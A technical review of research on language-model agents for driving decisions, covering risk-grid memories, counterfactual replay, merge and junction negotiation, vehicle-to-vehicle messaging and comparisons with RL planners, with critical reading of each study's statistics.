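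A second remedy is to compare scenes by where the danger lies. *RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the road around the ego vehicle into a grid of three lanes by five sections from rear to front, and rates each of the 15 cells from 0 (safe) to 3 (critical).

The numbers come mainly from a driver risk field, which models an area of danger around each vehicle based on its motion. RESPOND measures the overlap between two vehicles' fields as a fraction of one field, and assigns level 1 from 0.34, level 2 from 0.66 and level 3 at full overlap. In the ego vehicle's own lane it uses distance and time to collision instead, and it marks cells beyond the road edge as level 1. In the opening example, the cell behind and to the left should show more risk when the third car is travelling at 35 m/s, so the two scenes would no longer look alike.

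Fifteen cells with four levels each allow about a billion patterns, so most new scenes will not exactly match a stored one. RESPOND handles this with a second layer of partial patterns. Those for the front or rear suggest a manoeuvre, such as changing lane when the car ahead is too close, while those for the left or right rule out moving to that side. Every entry also produces a mirror image, so a crash on the left also produces a rule for the right.

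When the risk ahead or behind reaches 0.75, RESPOND first looks for an exact match with a trusted action and takes that action without consulting the language model. If it finds only partial patterns, they narrow the options and the model picks from those that remain. If nothing matches, the model decides from the risk numbers.

Chen and colleagues report that RESPOND reached a 100% success rate on four lanes at density 2.0 with 16 memory entries from six collisions. They report 70% for DiLu after about 40 collisions, and conclude that RESPOND learns roughly seven times as efficiently. That ratio is doubtful because Wen and colleagues reached DiLu's 70% with 40 memories, and DiLu also stores successful decisions, so the comparison is probably between six collisions and 40 memories of mixed origin.

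The effect of the memory within RESPOND is easier to interpret, though the paper doesn't report the number of runs. With GPT-4o mini on five lanes at density 3.0, Chen and colleagues measured 35% success with no memory, 50% with exact patterns only and 70% with both layers. Performance fell when they replaced exact matching with the nearest pattern in the memory. Two grids can be numerically close but require different actions, for instance if the one cell that differs is in the vehicle's target lane.

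Chen and colleagues also applied RESPOND to 53 risky lane changes from highD, and human experts judged its choice safer than the recorded driver's in 45 of them (84.9%). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they selected lane changes that left the car behind with a TTC below 4 s, so staying in lane would often have been safer. The test also didn't rely on stored cases. It mainly shows the value of the risk numbers, without which the share of choices judged safer fell to 72.6%.

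### Replaying the alternatives

After most crashes, RESPOND asks GPT-4o for a better action and stores the untested answer with full confidence. The system in *XMind* tests the alternatives in the simulator first. It uses GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, without retraining it.

XMind gives each nearby vehicle a risk value from 0 to 1. Usually this is the share of the rear vehicle's risk field that overlaps with the other vehicle's field. If the car ahead is doing less than 5 m/s and the ego vehicle is closing on it by more than 5 m/s, XMind uses TTC:

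$$r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{6 - \text{TTC}}{3},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The clip function sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and a car 24 m ahead is travelling at 4 m/s. The gap closes at 6 m/s, so the TTC is 4 s and the risk is (6 − 4)/3, or 0.67. XMind assigns risks below 0.5 to level 0, risks from 0.5 up to 0.7 to level 1 and anything higher to level 2, so this car is at level 1. A second later, if neither car has changed speed, the TTC is 3 s, the risk is 1 and the car is at level 2.

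After each practice drive, XMind picks one moment to examine. If the drive ended in a crash, it works backwards from the collision to the latest decision where some action could still have prevented it. This may not be the last decision before the crash. If there was no crash, XMind picks the moment of highest risk, if that risk reached level 1.

The simulator then restarts from a saved copy of that moment and tries every available meta-action. Each of these counterfactual rollouts lasts four seconds, with the meta-action taking up the first. Each action faces four traffic conditions. One leaves the traffic as it was, and the other three multiply the surrounding vehicles' kinematic values by some factor. For each condition XMind runs the remaining three seconds twice, once with a standard car-following formula in control and once with a program that always takes the least risky action. It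 then computes

$$q(a) = \frac{\text{conditions in which both continuations crash}}{4}$$

for each action $a$. If $q$ is 0, the action is recoverable. If $q$ is 0.5 or more, it is dangerous, and anything between is uncertain. Suppose that after "idle" neither continuation avoids a collision in two of the four conditions. Then $q$ is 0.5 and XMind labels "idle" dangerous. With only one such condition, $q$ would be 0.25 and the label would be uncertain.

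The definition of "recoverable" is loose. Only one of the two programs has to escape, and it can be a different one in each condition. A crash in the fifth second doesn't rule out the label either. GPT-6 Astra also might not drive like either program.

XMind scores each recoverable action as its progress minus half its risk and chooses the one with the highest score. Progress is the distance covered relative to a reference speed, and risk is the average peak over the four conditions. If "slower" has a progress of 0.3 and a risk of 0.4, it scores 0.1. A lane change with a progress of 0.5 and a risk of 0.6 scores 0.2, so XMind chooses it even though it is riskier.

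XMind stores a moment only if it has at least one recoverable and one dangerous action, since otherwise the choice of action made no clear difference. The stored record, called a risk capsule, lists the outcome of every action. CounterMem also replays alternatives, but it keeps only the failed action and a better one.

On the road, GPT-6 Astra first decides from the current scene and the two before it, without seeing any capsule. If any vehicle is at level 1 or above, XMind searches for capsules from the same type of road with the main threat in the same direction, and ranks them by a mix of text similarity and similarity of a 4 by 3 risk grid. If the best capsule's preferred action matches the one GPT-6 Astra chose, the car carries it out. If the two actions differ, the model sees the capsule and decides again.

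This protects a good decision from needless interference. But a wrong decision goes unchallenged if the capsule favors the same action or XMind finds no capsule.

In one recorded scene, GPT-6 Astra first chose "slower" because of a car ahead with a risk of 0.95. The capsule described a similar threat with a risk of 0.91. In that stored event, moving right had avoided a collision in all four conditions, while every continuation tested after the other four actions, including "slower", had ended in a collision. GPT-6 Astra then moved right instead. The replay had shown only that the right lane was usable in the stored scene, so the model still had to judge from the current description whether the lane was free.

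### Four memories on the same model

*XMind* compares four systems on GPT-6 Astra in highway-env, including DiLu, which retrieves past reasoning by text, and a single-driver version of KoMA. Each system built its memory from the same practice seeds, and the memory then stayed fixed. Each drive lasted 30 decisions, as in DiLu's original tests.

| System | Success, 4 lanes, density 2.5 | Success, 5 lanes, density 2.5 | Success, 5 lanes, density 3.0 | Mean speed in the densest setting | Input tokens per decision |
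|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 70.0% | 73.3% | 46.7% | 13.32 m/s | about 2,000 |
| KoMA | 73.3% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 14.89 m/s | about 5,800 |
| RESPOND | 86.7% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 10.61 m/s | about 1,000 |
| XMind | 93.3% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 10.98 m/s | about 3,100 |

The stated design is three rounds of 30 drives per setting, but the table may show the results of only 30 drives. All twelve success rates are whole multiples of 1/30, which would be unlikely with 90 drives each. If only 30 were counted, XMind succeeded in 25 drives in the densest setting and RESPOND in 23. Even with 90 drives, chance would produce a difference in success rates that large about one time in four if the systems were equally good. XMind did come first in all three settings, which is some evidence that it is better. Its lead over DiLu in the densest setting is too large to attribute to chance.

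The safer systems were also slower. In the densest setting on a simulated motorway, XMind averaged about 40 km/h and KoMA about 54 km/h. Slower cars cover less distance, which can be roughly corrected for by estimating distance as mean speed times mean duration. By that estimate, XMind crashed about once every 1.7 km, RESPOND every 1.1 km, KoMA every 0.8 km and DiLu every 0.4 km. The systems rank in the same order after this correction, so the shorter distances don't explain the difference.

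However, low speed also makes each encounter easier, and the comparison does not control for caution. In Jia and Li's merging scenarios, one sentence telling GPT-4o mini to drive defensively and to prefer "slower" when uncertain raised the collision-free rate to 98%. A script that always chose "slower" did equally well. Even adding about 800 tokens of irrelevant text raised the rate to 80%, higher than with any of their retrieval memories, apparently because the model then braked earlier. A memory may therefore improve the success rate only by making the model more cautious.

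XMind's safety margins in dense traffic were not unusually wide. Its lowest time to collision (TTC) in each successful drive averaged 4.44 s, compared with 5.70 s for RESPOND and 4.63 s for DiLu. These averages exclude drives that ended in a crash, which makes the systems that crashed most look safer than they were, because only their easier drives are counted.

### When the danger is real and close

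*A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents K-Risk, a collection of 31,398 dangerous events in real traffic, drawn from 20 public datasets. Huang, Li and colleagues kept the 10% of recorded frames with the highest driver risk, then looked for hard braking, hard acceleration or abrupt lane changes that brought vehicles dangerously close. The "extreme" subset has 1,036 events in which the time to collision was below 2 s or the predicted paths crossed within 2 s.

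The tests in *XMind* used part of this collection and a memory of 30 capsules, all from simulated drives. At each recorded moment, GPT-6 Astra chose an action with or without the capsules, and the four-second replay compared that action with the human driver's. On highD events, the model's choices lowered mean peak risk relative to the human driver by 1.68% without capsules and 3.64% with them. On events from NGSIM, a US traffic dataset, the reductions were 7.43% and 9.12%.

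On the extreme events, memory made the result slightly worse. Mean risk fell by 2.01% without capsules and by 1.76% with them. The share of decisions riskier than the human's rose from 10.15% (14 of 138) to 12.32% (17 of 138). *XMind* attributes the higher mean risk with capsules to two lane changes and one switch from "slower" to "idle", all prompted by retrieved capsules.

Three decisions are too few to show that memory generally does harm in extreme situations, but they are the kind of error that look-alike scenes produce. All 38 extreme events in this test involved sudden braking by the car ahead. A simulated capsule can match such a scene in its grid and wording even though the real gap leaves less time for a lane change. The disagreement check didn't prevent these errors because it controls only when the model is given a capsule, and the model can still follow one that doesn't apply.

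Huang and colleagues obtained a more favourable result with a language-model agent on 262 extreme events. After each failure, the agent received feedback and tried the same event again. It collided in 12 events at the first attempt, 7 at the second and 5 at the third, while the recorded human drivers collided in 14. The improvement shows that the agent could correct a known mistake in a known scene, which is much easier than recognising whether an old correction suits a new scene. Heye Huang also co-wrote RESPOND, XMind and K-Risk, so an outside group still needs to test this line of evidence.

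### What GPT-6 Astra gets wrong on its own

*XMind* also reports results with parts of the system removed, again on five lanes at density 3.0. These drives used different seeds from the comparison of the four systems, so the two sets of results can't be combined.

| What GPT-6 Astra had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Current scene only | 50.0% |
| Recent scenes, no capsules | 66.7% |
| Capsules chosen by text similarity only | 73.3% |
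| Capsules chosen by risk grid only | 80.0% |
| Full matching, but preferred actions not checked by replay | 78.9% |
| Full system | 83.3% |
| Full system, capsules from matching scenes | 90.0% |

When GPT-6 Astra was given only a description of the current scene, half the drives ended in a crash, even though the description included speeds and accelerations. Adding two earlier scenes raised the success rate by nearly 17 percentage points, because a single scene can't show how a gap or a neighbour's speed has been changing. To track these changes, the model needs a record of the last few seconds rather than a library of past crashes.

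Replay made less difference than the design might suggest. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's own reflection supplied the preferred action, and success fell from 83.3% to 78.9% (75 to 71 drives, if both rates are out of 90). A gap of that size would often arise by chance. How capsules are chosen seems to matter at least as much, because checked capsules chosen by text alone did worse than unchecked ones chosen by both text and risk. Using capsules from the same kind of road and traffic added another 6.7 points.

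The case for checking remembered advice is stronger outside driving. With one type of agent in Pu and colleagues' experiments, untested advice added 5.2 points to the average score, while the full system with tested corrections added 18.5. When they applied tested corrections to the wrong decisions, scores fell by 1.1 points, so each correction must also be matched to the right decision. A database or a proof checker also gives the same answer every time, whereas the outcome of a lane change depends on how the other drivers react.

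Even with recent scenes and unchecked memories, GPT-6 Astra still crashed in about one in five 30-second drives in dense traffic. Some of those crashes probably come from untested advice that sounds safe, such as slowing down. In one stored event, slowing down led to a collision under all four traffic conditions, and the way to avoid a crash was to move right.

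## Where do language models fail when vehicles compete for the same space?

Two drivers who head for the same stretch of road have to work out who goes first, usually within seconds and without speaking. Slowing down settles this only if the other driver keeps going. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), of Delft University of Technology, tested how language models handle the problem. They put OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, into a simulated merge that pairs of people had already driven.

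### A merge without right of way

The track looks like an upside-down Y. Two cars come out of tunnels on the two branches and approach the point where the branches join, and neither has right of way. The drivers control only their cars' acceleration, not steering, and can't talk to each other. The 11 starting conditions differ in the cars' speeds and positions. In the original experiment, two people drove at the same time, using pedals and viewing the track from above. The comparison uses the 962 human trials left after excluding collisions.

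In the new trials, a separate copy of the same model drove each car. Once a second, each copy received both cars' speeds, the distance between them, its distance to the merge point and a history of the last two seconds. It chose whether to merge first or yield, then listed 20 accelerations for the next four seconds. The simulator applied the first five, then prompted each copy again. These accelerations gave the models much finer control than highway-env's five meta-actions. Each model drove every condition ten times, for a total of 110 trials.

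| | Humans | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Average gap when the first car reached the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Average deviation from the starting speed | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Trials in which both cars clearly changed speed | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Gemini collided in 28 of 110 trials. In the other 82, its average gap was almost identical to the human one. o3 avoided collisions by leaving about two car lengths between the cars, while people left less than one. In nearly all of o3's trials both cars changed speed, whereas with human drivers often only one did.

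Mohammad and colleagues then examined what decided who went first. They used two quantities. The projected headway $h$ is how far ahead a car would be at the merge point if both cars kept their speeds, and $\Delta v$ is how much faster it is at the start. For the left car they fitted

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{left first})}{1-P(\text{left first})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 h + \beta_2\,\Delta v$$

The coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure how strongly each quantity affects the outcome. The last two columns below give the fitted probabilities for a left car with a projected headway of 2 m.

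| | $\beta_1$ (headway) | $\beta_2$ (relative speed) | Left goes first, equal speeds | Left goes first, left 0.8 m/s faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.11 | −3.30 | 87% | 33% |
| o3 | 1.11 | −0.57 (not significant) | 93% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | +2.12 | 75% | 94% |

People, o3 and Gemini all depend on projected headway, but they differ in how they respond to relative speed. For a given projected headway, a faster car must start further back, because it gains ground on the way. People therefore seem to let the car that is ahead now go first, even when the other would just overtake it before the merge point. o3 barely accounts for the difference in speed, and Gemini reverses the human pattern.

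This is the clearest difference in the data, but it can't fully explain Gemini's collisions. If both copies of a model consistently let the faster car go first, they would never collide, even if that is unlike human driving. o3 also made little use of relative speed but had no collisions, presumably because its wide gaps left room for mistakes. Some of Gemini's collisions probably came from two copies making incompatible decisions, or from accelerations that didn't fit the decision. The fitted equation also excludes trials that ended in a collision, so it describes only successful merges.

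The difference could matter more with a person in the other car, though nobody has run that trial. In the last column, a human driver in the slower car would usually expect to go first, and Gemini in the faster car would almost always try to go first too.

### Changing the prompt

When Mohammad and colleagues removed one part of the prompt at a time, o3 showed the human response to relative speed in three of the seven versions: the one without its previous plan, the one without the explicit choice between merging and yielding, and the one without the instruction to keep a careful distance. These versions still gave the speeds and distances in the same words. For o3, this counts against their suggestion that a written description may not support reasoning about headway and relative speed at the same time. They think o3 may have given its earlier plan priority over new information about speed.

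| Removed from the prompt | o3, collisions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 25.45% |
| History of the last two seconds | 2.73% | 38.18% |
| Previous plan | 2.73% | 16.36% |
| Instruction to avoid collisions | 3.64% | 30.91% |
| Instruction to drive like a human | 1.82% | 14.55% |
| Instruction to keep a careful distance | 0.91% | 26.36% |
| Instruction to reassess regularly | 0.91% | 27.27% |
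| Choice between merging first and yielding | 0.91% | 38.18% |

Removing parts of the prompt affected the two models differently, so a designer who tuned it on o3 would have made Gemini worse. Without the choice between merging and yielding, o3 matched all five qualitative features of human driving that the study checked, while Gemini's collision rate rose by half. Without the previous plan, o3 again matched all five, but Gemini matched only two and collided less often.

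The individual numbers are less certain. According to the paper's text, each version ran for 55 trials, but a collision rate of 0.91% means one collision in 110 trials. Even with 110 trials, changes as large as Gemini's largest would each arise by chance about one time in 20, and each model had seven comparisons. None of o3's increases exceeds four collisions.

The study tested only two models, both from 2025, on a one-dimensional road. Each model met only its own copy and received exact positions and speeds. Mohammad and colleagues wanted to know whether language models can stand in for human drivers in safety tests of automated vehicles. They did not propose either model as a vehicle controller, which need not drive like a person. But a collision in a quarter of merges is a failure for either use, especially since the prompt told the model to avoid collisions.

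### Right of way at a junction

A model has an easier task when rules determine who goes first. In *LIDSA*, Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah (2026) have a language model manage a simulated junction that has no traffic lights, but the model doesn't drive the cars. Each vehicle announces its intended turn and priority class, and the model assigns each of the four approaches one of three roles: go, yield, or share the junction at reduced speed. A program converts the roles into speeds.

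The model has to follow a fixed order of rules. Emergency vehicles go first, and any vehicle whose path crosses theirs yields. If two crossing approaches have similarly long queues, they share. The model settles every other conflict by priority class, then by waiting time, then by queue size.

To choose a model, Lakas and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios that tested each candidate on the rules, tie-breaks, congestion, answer format, and whether it answered repeated questions the same way. They queried each model 67 times in total.

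| | Correct assignments | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.8% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 99.3% | 1.6 s |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 2.6 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 3.0 s |
| Kimi K2 | 91.9% | 5.2 s |

Four of the five models, including small and cheap ones, applied a written order of priority almost perfectly. But a short conventional program could apply the same order without errors, so the benchmark doesn't show what the language model adds. In simulation with medium traffic, LIDSA cut the average delay from 204 s with fixed traffic lights to 22 s. None of the four systems it was compared with used its priority rules, so the gain may come from the rules and the speed control instead of the model. At that traffic level, LIDSA queried the model only about 19 times in an hour of simulated time and took nearly 1,600 other answers from a table of earlier ones.

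A correct assignment also doesn't guarantee a comfortable crossing. The program gives a yielding car the speed

$$v = \frac{d}{T_{\text{clear}}}$$

where $d$ is its distance to the stop line and $T_{\text{clear}}$ is the time until the other car has left the junction. Suppose the other car is 55 m from the line at 13.9 m/s and needs 0.9 s to cross. It will be clear in about 4.9 s, so a yielding car 60 m away receives a speed of about 12 m/s and reaches the line just as the junction clears. The formula allows for an extra safety margin, but Lakas and colleagues set it to zero. The post-encroachment time could then easily be under 1 s, and Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive and Learnable Cooperative Driving Automation*, count anything below 1.5 s as a severe conflict.

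LIDSA has a collision monitor that works independently of the model, dividing the junction into tiles and checking them at every step. If two vehicles on crossing paths are in the same tile, the monitor limits the later one to 2 m/s until the tile is free. This matters most when two approaches share the junction, because the model then sets no order between individual cars. Lakas and colleagues don't report the number of collisions or interventions by the monitor, so it is unclear how many bad assignments the monitor had to compensate for. The fallback for a missing answer also looks risky, because LIDSA tells every approach near the junction to go if the model takes longer than 30 s, although this never happened in their runs.

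In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a left turn across the path of an oncoming car driven by a human. The automated car used a formula to score five manoeuvres, then a small Llama 3 model to correct the choice based on the other driver's apparent intentions. The same person drove the other car in a simulator for all the runs, 30 at each of three starting speeds. At the two higher starting speeds, conflicts lasted about 35% less time than with a standard car-following formula and about 10% less than with a planner based on game theory.

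A car can end a conflict quickly by forcing its way through, so a shorter conflict isn't necessarily a safer one, and Dong and colleagues report no collision counts. Even with their most compact description of the scene, the model took an average of 3.88 s to respond. A real car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 39 m before the first answer arrived, almost all of the 40 m between its starting point and the centre of the junction.

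### Four kinds of failure

The failures in these experiments, and in three others with cooperating vehicles, fall into four groups: misjudged motion, misapplied priority, excessive yielding, and inconsistent answers to the same input. A collision can belong to more than one group.

The failure with the strongest evidence is misjudged motion. The Delft merges show it, and so does a test by Fang and colleagues in which GPT-4o mini controlled four connected cars in highway-env. At a junction, the system detected a conflict between two cars and told one to speed up and the other to slow down. The passing order was clear, but the car told to slow down was moving too fast to do so in time and hit the other. When the model received a similar failure from its memory, it reversed the order and both cars got through. Models also need information about how the traffic has been moving. Gemini collided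 more often without its two-second history, and GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, drove better in dense traffic when it received recent scenes as well as the current one.

Models misapply priority less often, at least when the prompt spells out the rules. Kimi K2 got about 8% of LIDSA's assignments wrong, and the other models about 1%. The risk is greater when a system has the model weigh factors that don't affect right of way under traffic law. Dong and colleagues rank a person's errand above that person's actions and driving style, and their sample prompt includes a passenger who is in a hurry. Being in a hurry doesn't give a left-turning car right of way over oncoming traffic. Dong and colleagues don't report how often such a remark changed the decision.

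Excessive yielding doesn't show up in collision counts. In *CoLMDriver*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested LMDrive, an earlier language-model driver, in CARLA with several automated cars on conflicting routes. Pairs of cars stopped close together, each waiting for the other, and LMDrive completed only 58% of its total route distance. o3's tendency to change both cars' speeds is a milder form of the same problem. Dong and colleagues warn that their system may yield too much to cautious drivers and fail to anticipate aggressive ones who push in, but they give no figures for either.

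Inconsistent answers are harder to separate from the other failures. Gemini had 28 collisions in the Delft study. That number would be a multiple of ten if each of the 11 starting conditions had always led to the same outcome, so at least one condition led to a collision in some runs and a safe merge in others. Mohammad and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves considerable randomness in the output, and didn't test lower values. Lakas and colleagues set the temperature to zero and reused stored answers. This makes a system more predictable, but the system also repeats any stored mistake whenever the same situation comes up.

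### Do messages between vehicles help?

If the trouble is that two drivers reach incompatible decisions, an obvious remedy is to let them communicate. The system by Fang and colleagues, called CoDrivingLLM, has a conflict coordinator for this. It compares when two vehicles would reach the point where their paths cross:

$$\Delta\text{TTCP} = \left|\frac{d_i}{v_i} - \frac{d_j}{v_j}\right|$$

Here $d$ is each vehicle's distance to that point and $v$ is its speed. A car 20 m away at 10 m/s arrives after 2 s, and one 30 m away at 8 m/s arrives after 3.75 s. The difference is 1.75 s, and the coordinator treats any difference up to 2 s as a serious danger. A language model then recommends which car should go first, based on the conflict and on traffic rules, such as the rule that turning cars yield to cars going straight. Each car makes its own decision after receiving the recommendation.

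The coordinator raised the success rate from 33% to 75% in merges and from 15% to 78% at junctions, where success meant that all four cars arrived safely. On an open motorway the rate was 100% with or without it. Fang and colleagues report running each setting 20 times, which can't produce a rate of 33% or 78%, but the gains are too large to put down to chance. They came from a shared coordinator that could see every conflict and arbitrate between the cars, rather than from the cars bargaining with one another.

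A conventional method can also settle conflicts between vehicles. With memory added, CoDrivingLLM succeeded in 90% of junction runs, compared with 85% for an older optimisation method, a difference of one run in 20. A reinforcement-learning planner trained for several vehicles succeeded in 20%.

CoLMDriver comes closer to a real negotiation. Cars whose planned paths conflict form a group and take turns sending plain-language messages, written by a small 3-billion-parameter model. After each round, an evaluator turns the conversation into an intention for each car, and the car's path planner plans the path it would follow. A formula scores these paths for safety and efficiency, while a language model judges whether all the cars agree. If any score is too low, the evaluator adds a criticism to the next round. Meanwhile, a faster planner keeps driving each car, so the cars don't have to wait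 for the negotiation to end.

Liu and colleagues tested CoLMDriver on InterDrive, their own benchmark of 92 tasks with two to eight automated cars at junctions, in merges and in lane changes. They report a success rate 11% higher, in relative terms, than existing methods. CoLMDriver succeeded in 80% of tasks, compared with 72% for a simple system that lets cars pass in an order set by traffic rules. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in five.

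| Success rate on InterDrive | Fixed order from traffic rules | CoLMDriver |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 72% | 72% |
| Merges | 90% | 92% |
| Lane changes | 25% | 50% |
| All tasks | 72% | 80% |

Negotiation worked no better than the fixed order at junctions and barely better in merges. It helped in lane changes, probably because traffic rules give less guidance on who goes first when two cars side by side need to swap lanes.

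Liu and colleagues also tested CoLMDriver with parts removed. Without negotiation, it succeeded in 13% of tasks. When every car negotiated with every other, it succeeded in none, because the cars kept stopping and completed only about 10% of their routes. Limiting negotiation to cars in conflict raised success to 65%, still below the simple rule of a fixed order. Adding the scores for safety and efficiency raised it to 74%, and adding the check for agreement raised it to 80%. Negotiation became competitive once a program calculated where the agreed plan would take each car, which language models do badly.

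*CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains cars to communicate with each other. The project, Talking Vehicles, uses CARLA scenarios in which GPT-4o mini sends a message and picks a manoeuvre every half second. After a failure involving poor cooperation, the cars discuss it. Each first reviews a few moments from its own record, with sampling weighted heavily towards those just before a collision. One car then proposes a group strategy, the others criticise and revise it, and each records its own part for future prompts. DiLu and AgentsCoDriver correct one driver's decisions at a time, whereas CoopReflect also corrects the messages between cars.

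The table gives collision rates. "Own corrections" are versions modelled on DiLu (silent) and AgentsCoDriver (talking). Each result comes from three training runs, with 30 test drives per run.

| | Merge, set up for an accident | Merge, random positions | Motorway exit, set up for an accident | Left turn with blocked view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, silent | 100% | 41.1% | 33.3% | 93.3% |
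| No training, talking | 67.2% | 45.6% | 53.3% | 85.6% |
| Own corrections, silent | 35.6% | 8.9% | 33.9% | 64.4% |
| Own corrections, talking | 40.0% | 22.8% | 49.4% | 43.3% |
| Joint debriefing, talking | 6.7% | 24.4% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

Messages clearly help when one car can see something that another can't. In the left turn, a line of trucks hides the oncoming traffic, and the leading truck can warn the turning car. On the motorway, where the cars see each other but want the same space, exchanging messages without joint training often made things worse, and at the exit it raised the collision rate by 15 to 20 percentage points. Cui and colleagues found that the models either sent unhelpful messages or received sensible ones and then chose manoeuvres that didn't fit them. After debriefing, the cars settled on short signals such as "hold" and "go", because the models had trouble understanding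 one another's longer messages.

Joint debriefing gave the lowest collision rate in all three scenarios set up for an accident. In merges from random positions, however, cars that did not communicate and used only their own corrections had a collision rate of 8.9%, compared with 24.4% for joint debriefing. The debriefing results varied widely between the three training runs, so a single bad run may account for much of that gap. Cui and colleagues also allowed each method up to three restarts when training went wrong, because the models' randomness could corrupt what they had learned. The published rates are therefore somewhat better than a single attempt would give.

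GPT-4o mini was also too slow, taking about ten seconds of real time for each half-second step. Cui and colleagues trained a much smaller model on GPT-4o mini's successful drives. The smaller model answered in under half a second and never collided in the merges set up to cause an accident. But when it had to overtake a stopped truck on a clear road, it succeeded in only 14% of drives and ran out of time in the rest, because it had learned to wait even when there was no danger.

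### When the other road user cannot communicate

Most cars on the road today can't take part in these conversations, and neither can pedestrians. LIDSA assumes that every vehicle announces its intentions, and Lakas and colleagues leave mixed traffic to future work. CoDrivingLLM includes ordinary cars, which don't share their intentions and follow standard formulas for human driving. When a connected car and an ordinary car conflict, the coordinator can advise only the connected car to give way. Fang and colleagues don't report how the success rate changes as the share of ordinary cars grows.

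Messages can still help if a third vehicle has a better view. In one Talking Vehicles scenario, a car tries to overtake a broken-down truck by using the opposite lane. The truck can send messages, but the oncoming car can't. The overtaking car collided in 93% of drives without messages or training, and in 1% after joint debriefing with the truck. The truck's warnings alerted it to the oncoming car, which it could then avoid by waiting. This may not work in a merge, where both drivers can end up waiting.

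Dong and colleagues communicate with human drivers through a text display on the outside of the car, which shows sentences such as "I am slowing down; please go ahead." In one run they describe, the car using a car-following formula slowed down and both cars got stuck, while the car using a game-theory planner accelerated and forced the human to brake hard. The language model's car announced what it would do and got through without either problem. However, the experiment changed the planner and the display together, so its results don't show how much the display contributed. The driver also had 30 runs per setting to get used to the messages, whereas a stranger on the road would have to read and trust one within a few seconds.

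Without a data link or a display, drivers can rely only on each other's movements. People in the Delft simulator drove under these conditions and collided in fewer than 3% of their merges. One cue they used was relative speed, which o3 mostly ignored and Gemini interpreted backwards.

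## On familiar roads, does a language model crash less than an RL planner?

In 2025, Anvar and colleagues at the University of Virginia compared two small language models with a deep Q-network, an RL planner of the kind already in use. All three models received the same four numbers, chose from the same five meta-actions and faced the same 100 test drives on each road. The safer language model did about as well as the RL planner on two roads and better on the third. It also drove much more slowly on all three roads.

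### The Virginia experiment

The three roads were highway-env's standard motorway, a version called highway-fast that takes less computing, and the merge. Anvar and colleagues trained the RL planner for 50,000 steps on highway-fast only, so the merge was new to it. They did not train the language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, on any of the roads.

A drive counts as a success if it ends without a collision. The speed score places the mean speed $\bar{v}$, in m/s, on a scale from 20 to 30 m/s:

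$$\text{speed score} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\bar{v} - 20}{10},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

| Road | Planner | Success rate | Speed score | Mean speed | Lane changes per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | RL | 89% | 0.68 | 26.8 m/s | 4.47 |
| Highway | Gemma3-12B | 91% | 0.07 | 20.7 m/s | 0 |
| Highway | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.23 | 22.3 m/s | 0.06 |
| Highway-fast | RL | 79% | 0.64 | 26.4 m/s | 3.61 |
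| Highway-fast | Gemma3-12B | 94% | 0.05 | 20.5 m/s | 0 |
| Highway-fast | Qwen3-14B | 72% | 0.26 | 22.6 m/s | 0.03 |
| Merge | RL | 73% | 0.74 | 27.4 m/s | 1.07 |
| Merge | Gemma3-12B | 75% | 0.14 | 21.4 m/s | 0 |
| Merge | Qwen3-14B | 31% | 0.56 | 25.6 m/s | 0.01 |

Gemma had the highest success rate on every road, but it never changed lanes and stayed close to 20 m/s. Qwen crashed in 69 of its 100 merges. It drove faster there than on the other roads and rarely changed lanes, so it probably held its speed while cars joined in front of it.

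With 100 drives per setting, small differences mean little. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a success rate $\hat{p}$ observed in $n$ drives:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The interval runs from 81% to 94% for 89 successes in 100 drives, and from 84% to 95% for 91 successes. Two equally safe planners would differ by at least two crashes about seven times in ten, so the highway drives don't show whether Gemma or the RL planner is safer. Distinguishing a true success rate of 89% from one of 91% would take roughly 3,500 drives with each planner. The merge results, 73% and 75%, are just as close.

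On highway-fast the intervals are 70% to 86% for the RL planner and 88% to 97% for Gemma, so chance in the test traffic is unlikely to explain the gap. Every planner faced the same traffic seeds, so comparing them drive by drive would detect smaller differences, but the paper gives only totals.

### Why slow driving scores well

Part of the explanation is that, according to Anvar and colleagues, the language models ignored the prompt's instruction to aim for about 30 m/s when safe. In one example, the ego vehicle was travelling at 25 m/s with a time to collision (TTC) of 6 s in its own lane. The guidelines allowed it to speed up, and the researchers judge that a human would have done so, but both models chose "idle". In another, at 28 m/s with a TTC of 8 s ahead, Gemma chose "faster" and Qwen chose "idle".

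However, the same prompt opened by putting safety first, and its guideline about 30 m/s allowed slowing down "when unsure". The RL planner, by contrast, was rewarded for speed at every step. The two kinds of planner therefore had different goals, so their success rates reflect those goals as well as driving skill. A better test would compare crash rates at equal speed, for example by training several RL planners with different rewards for speed.

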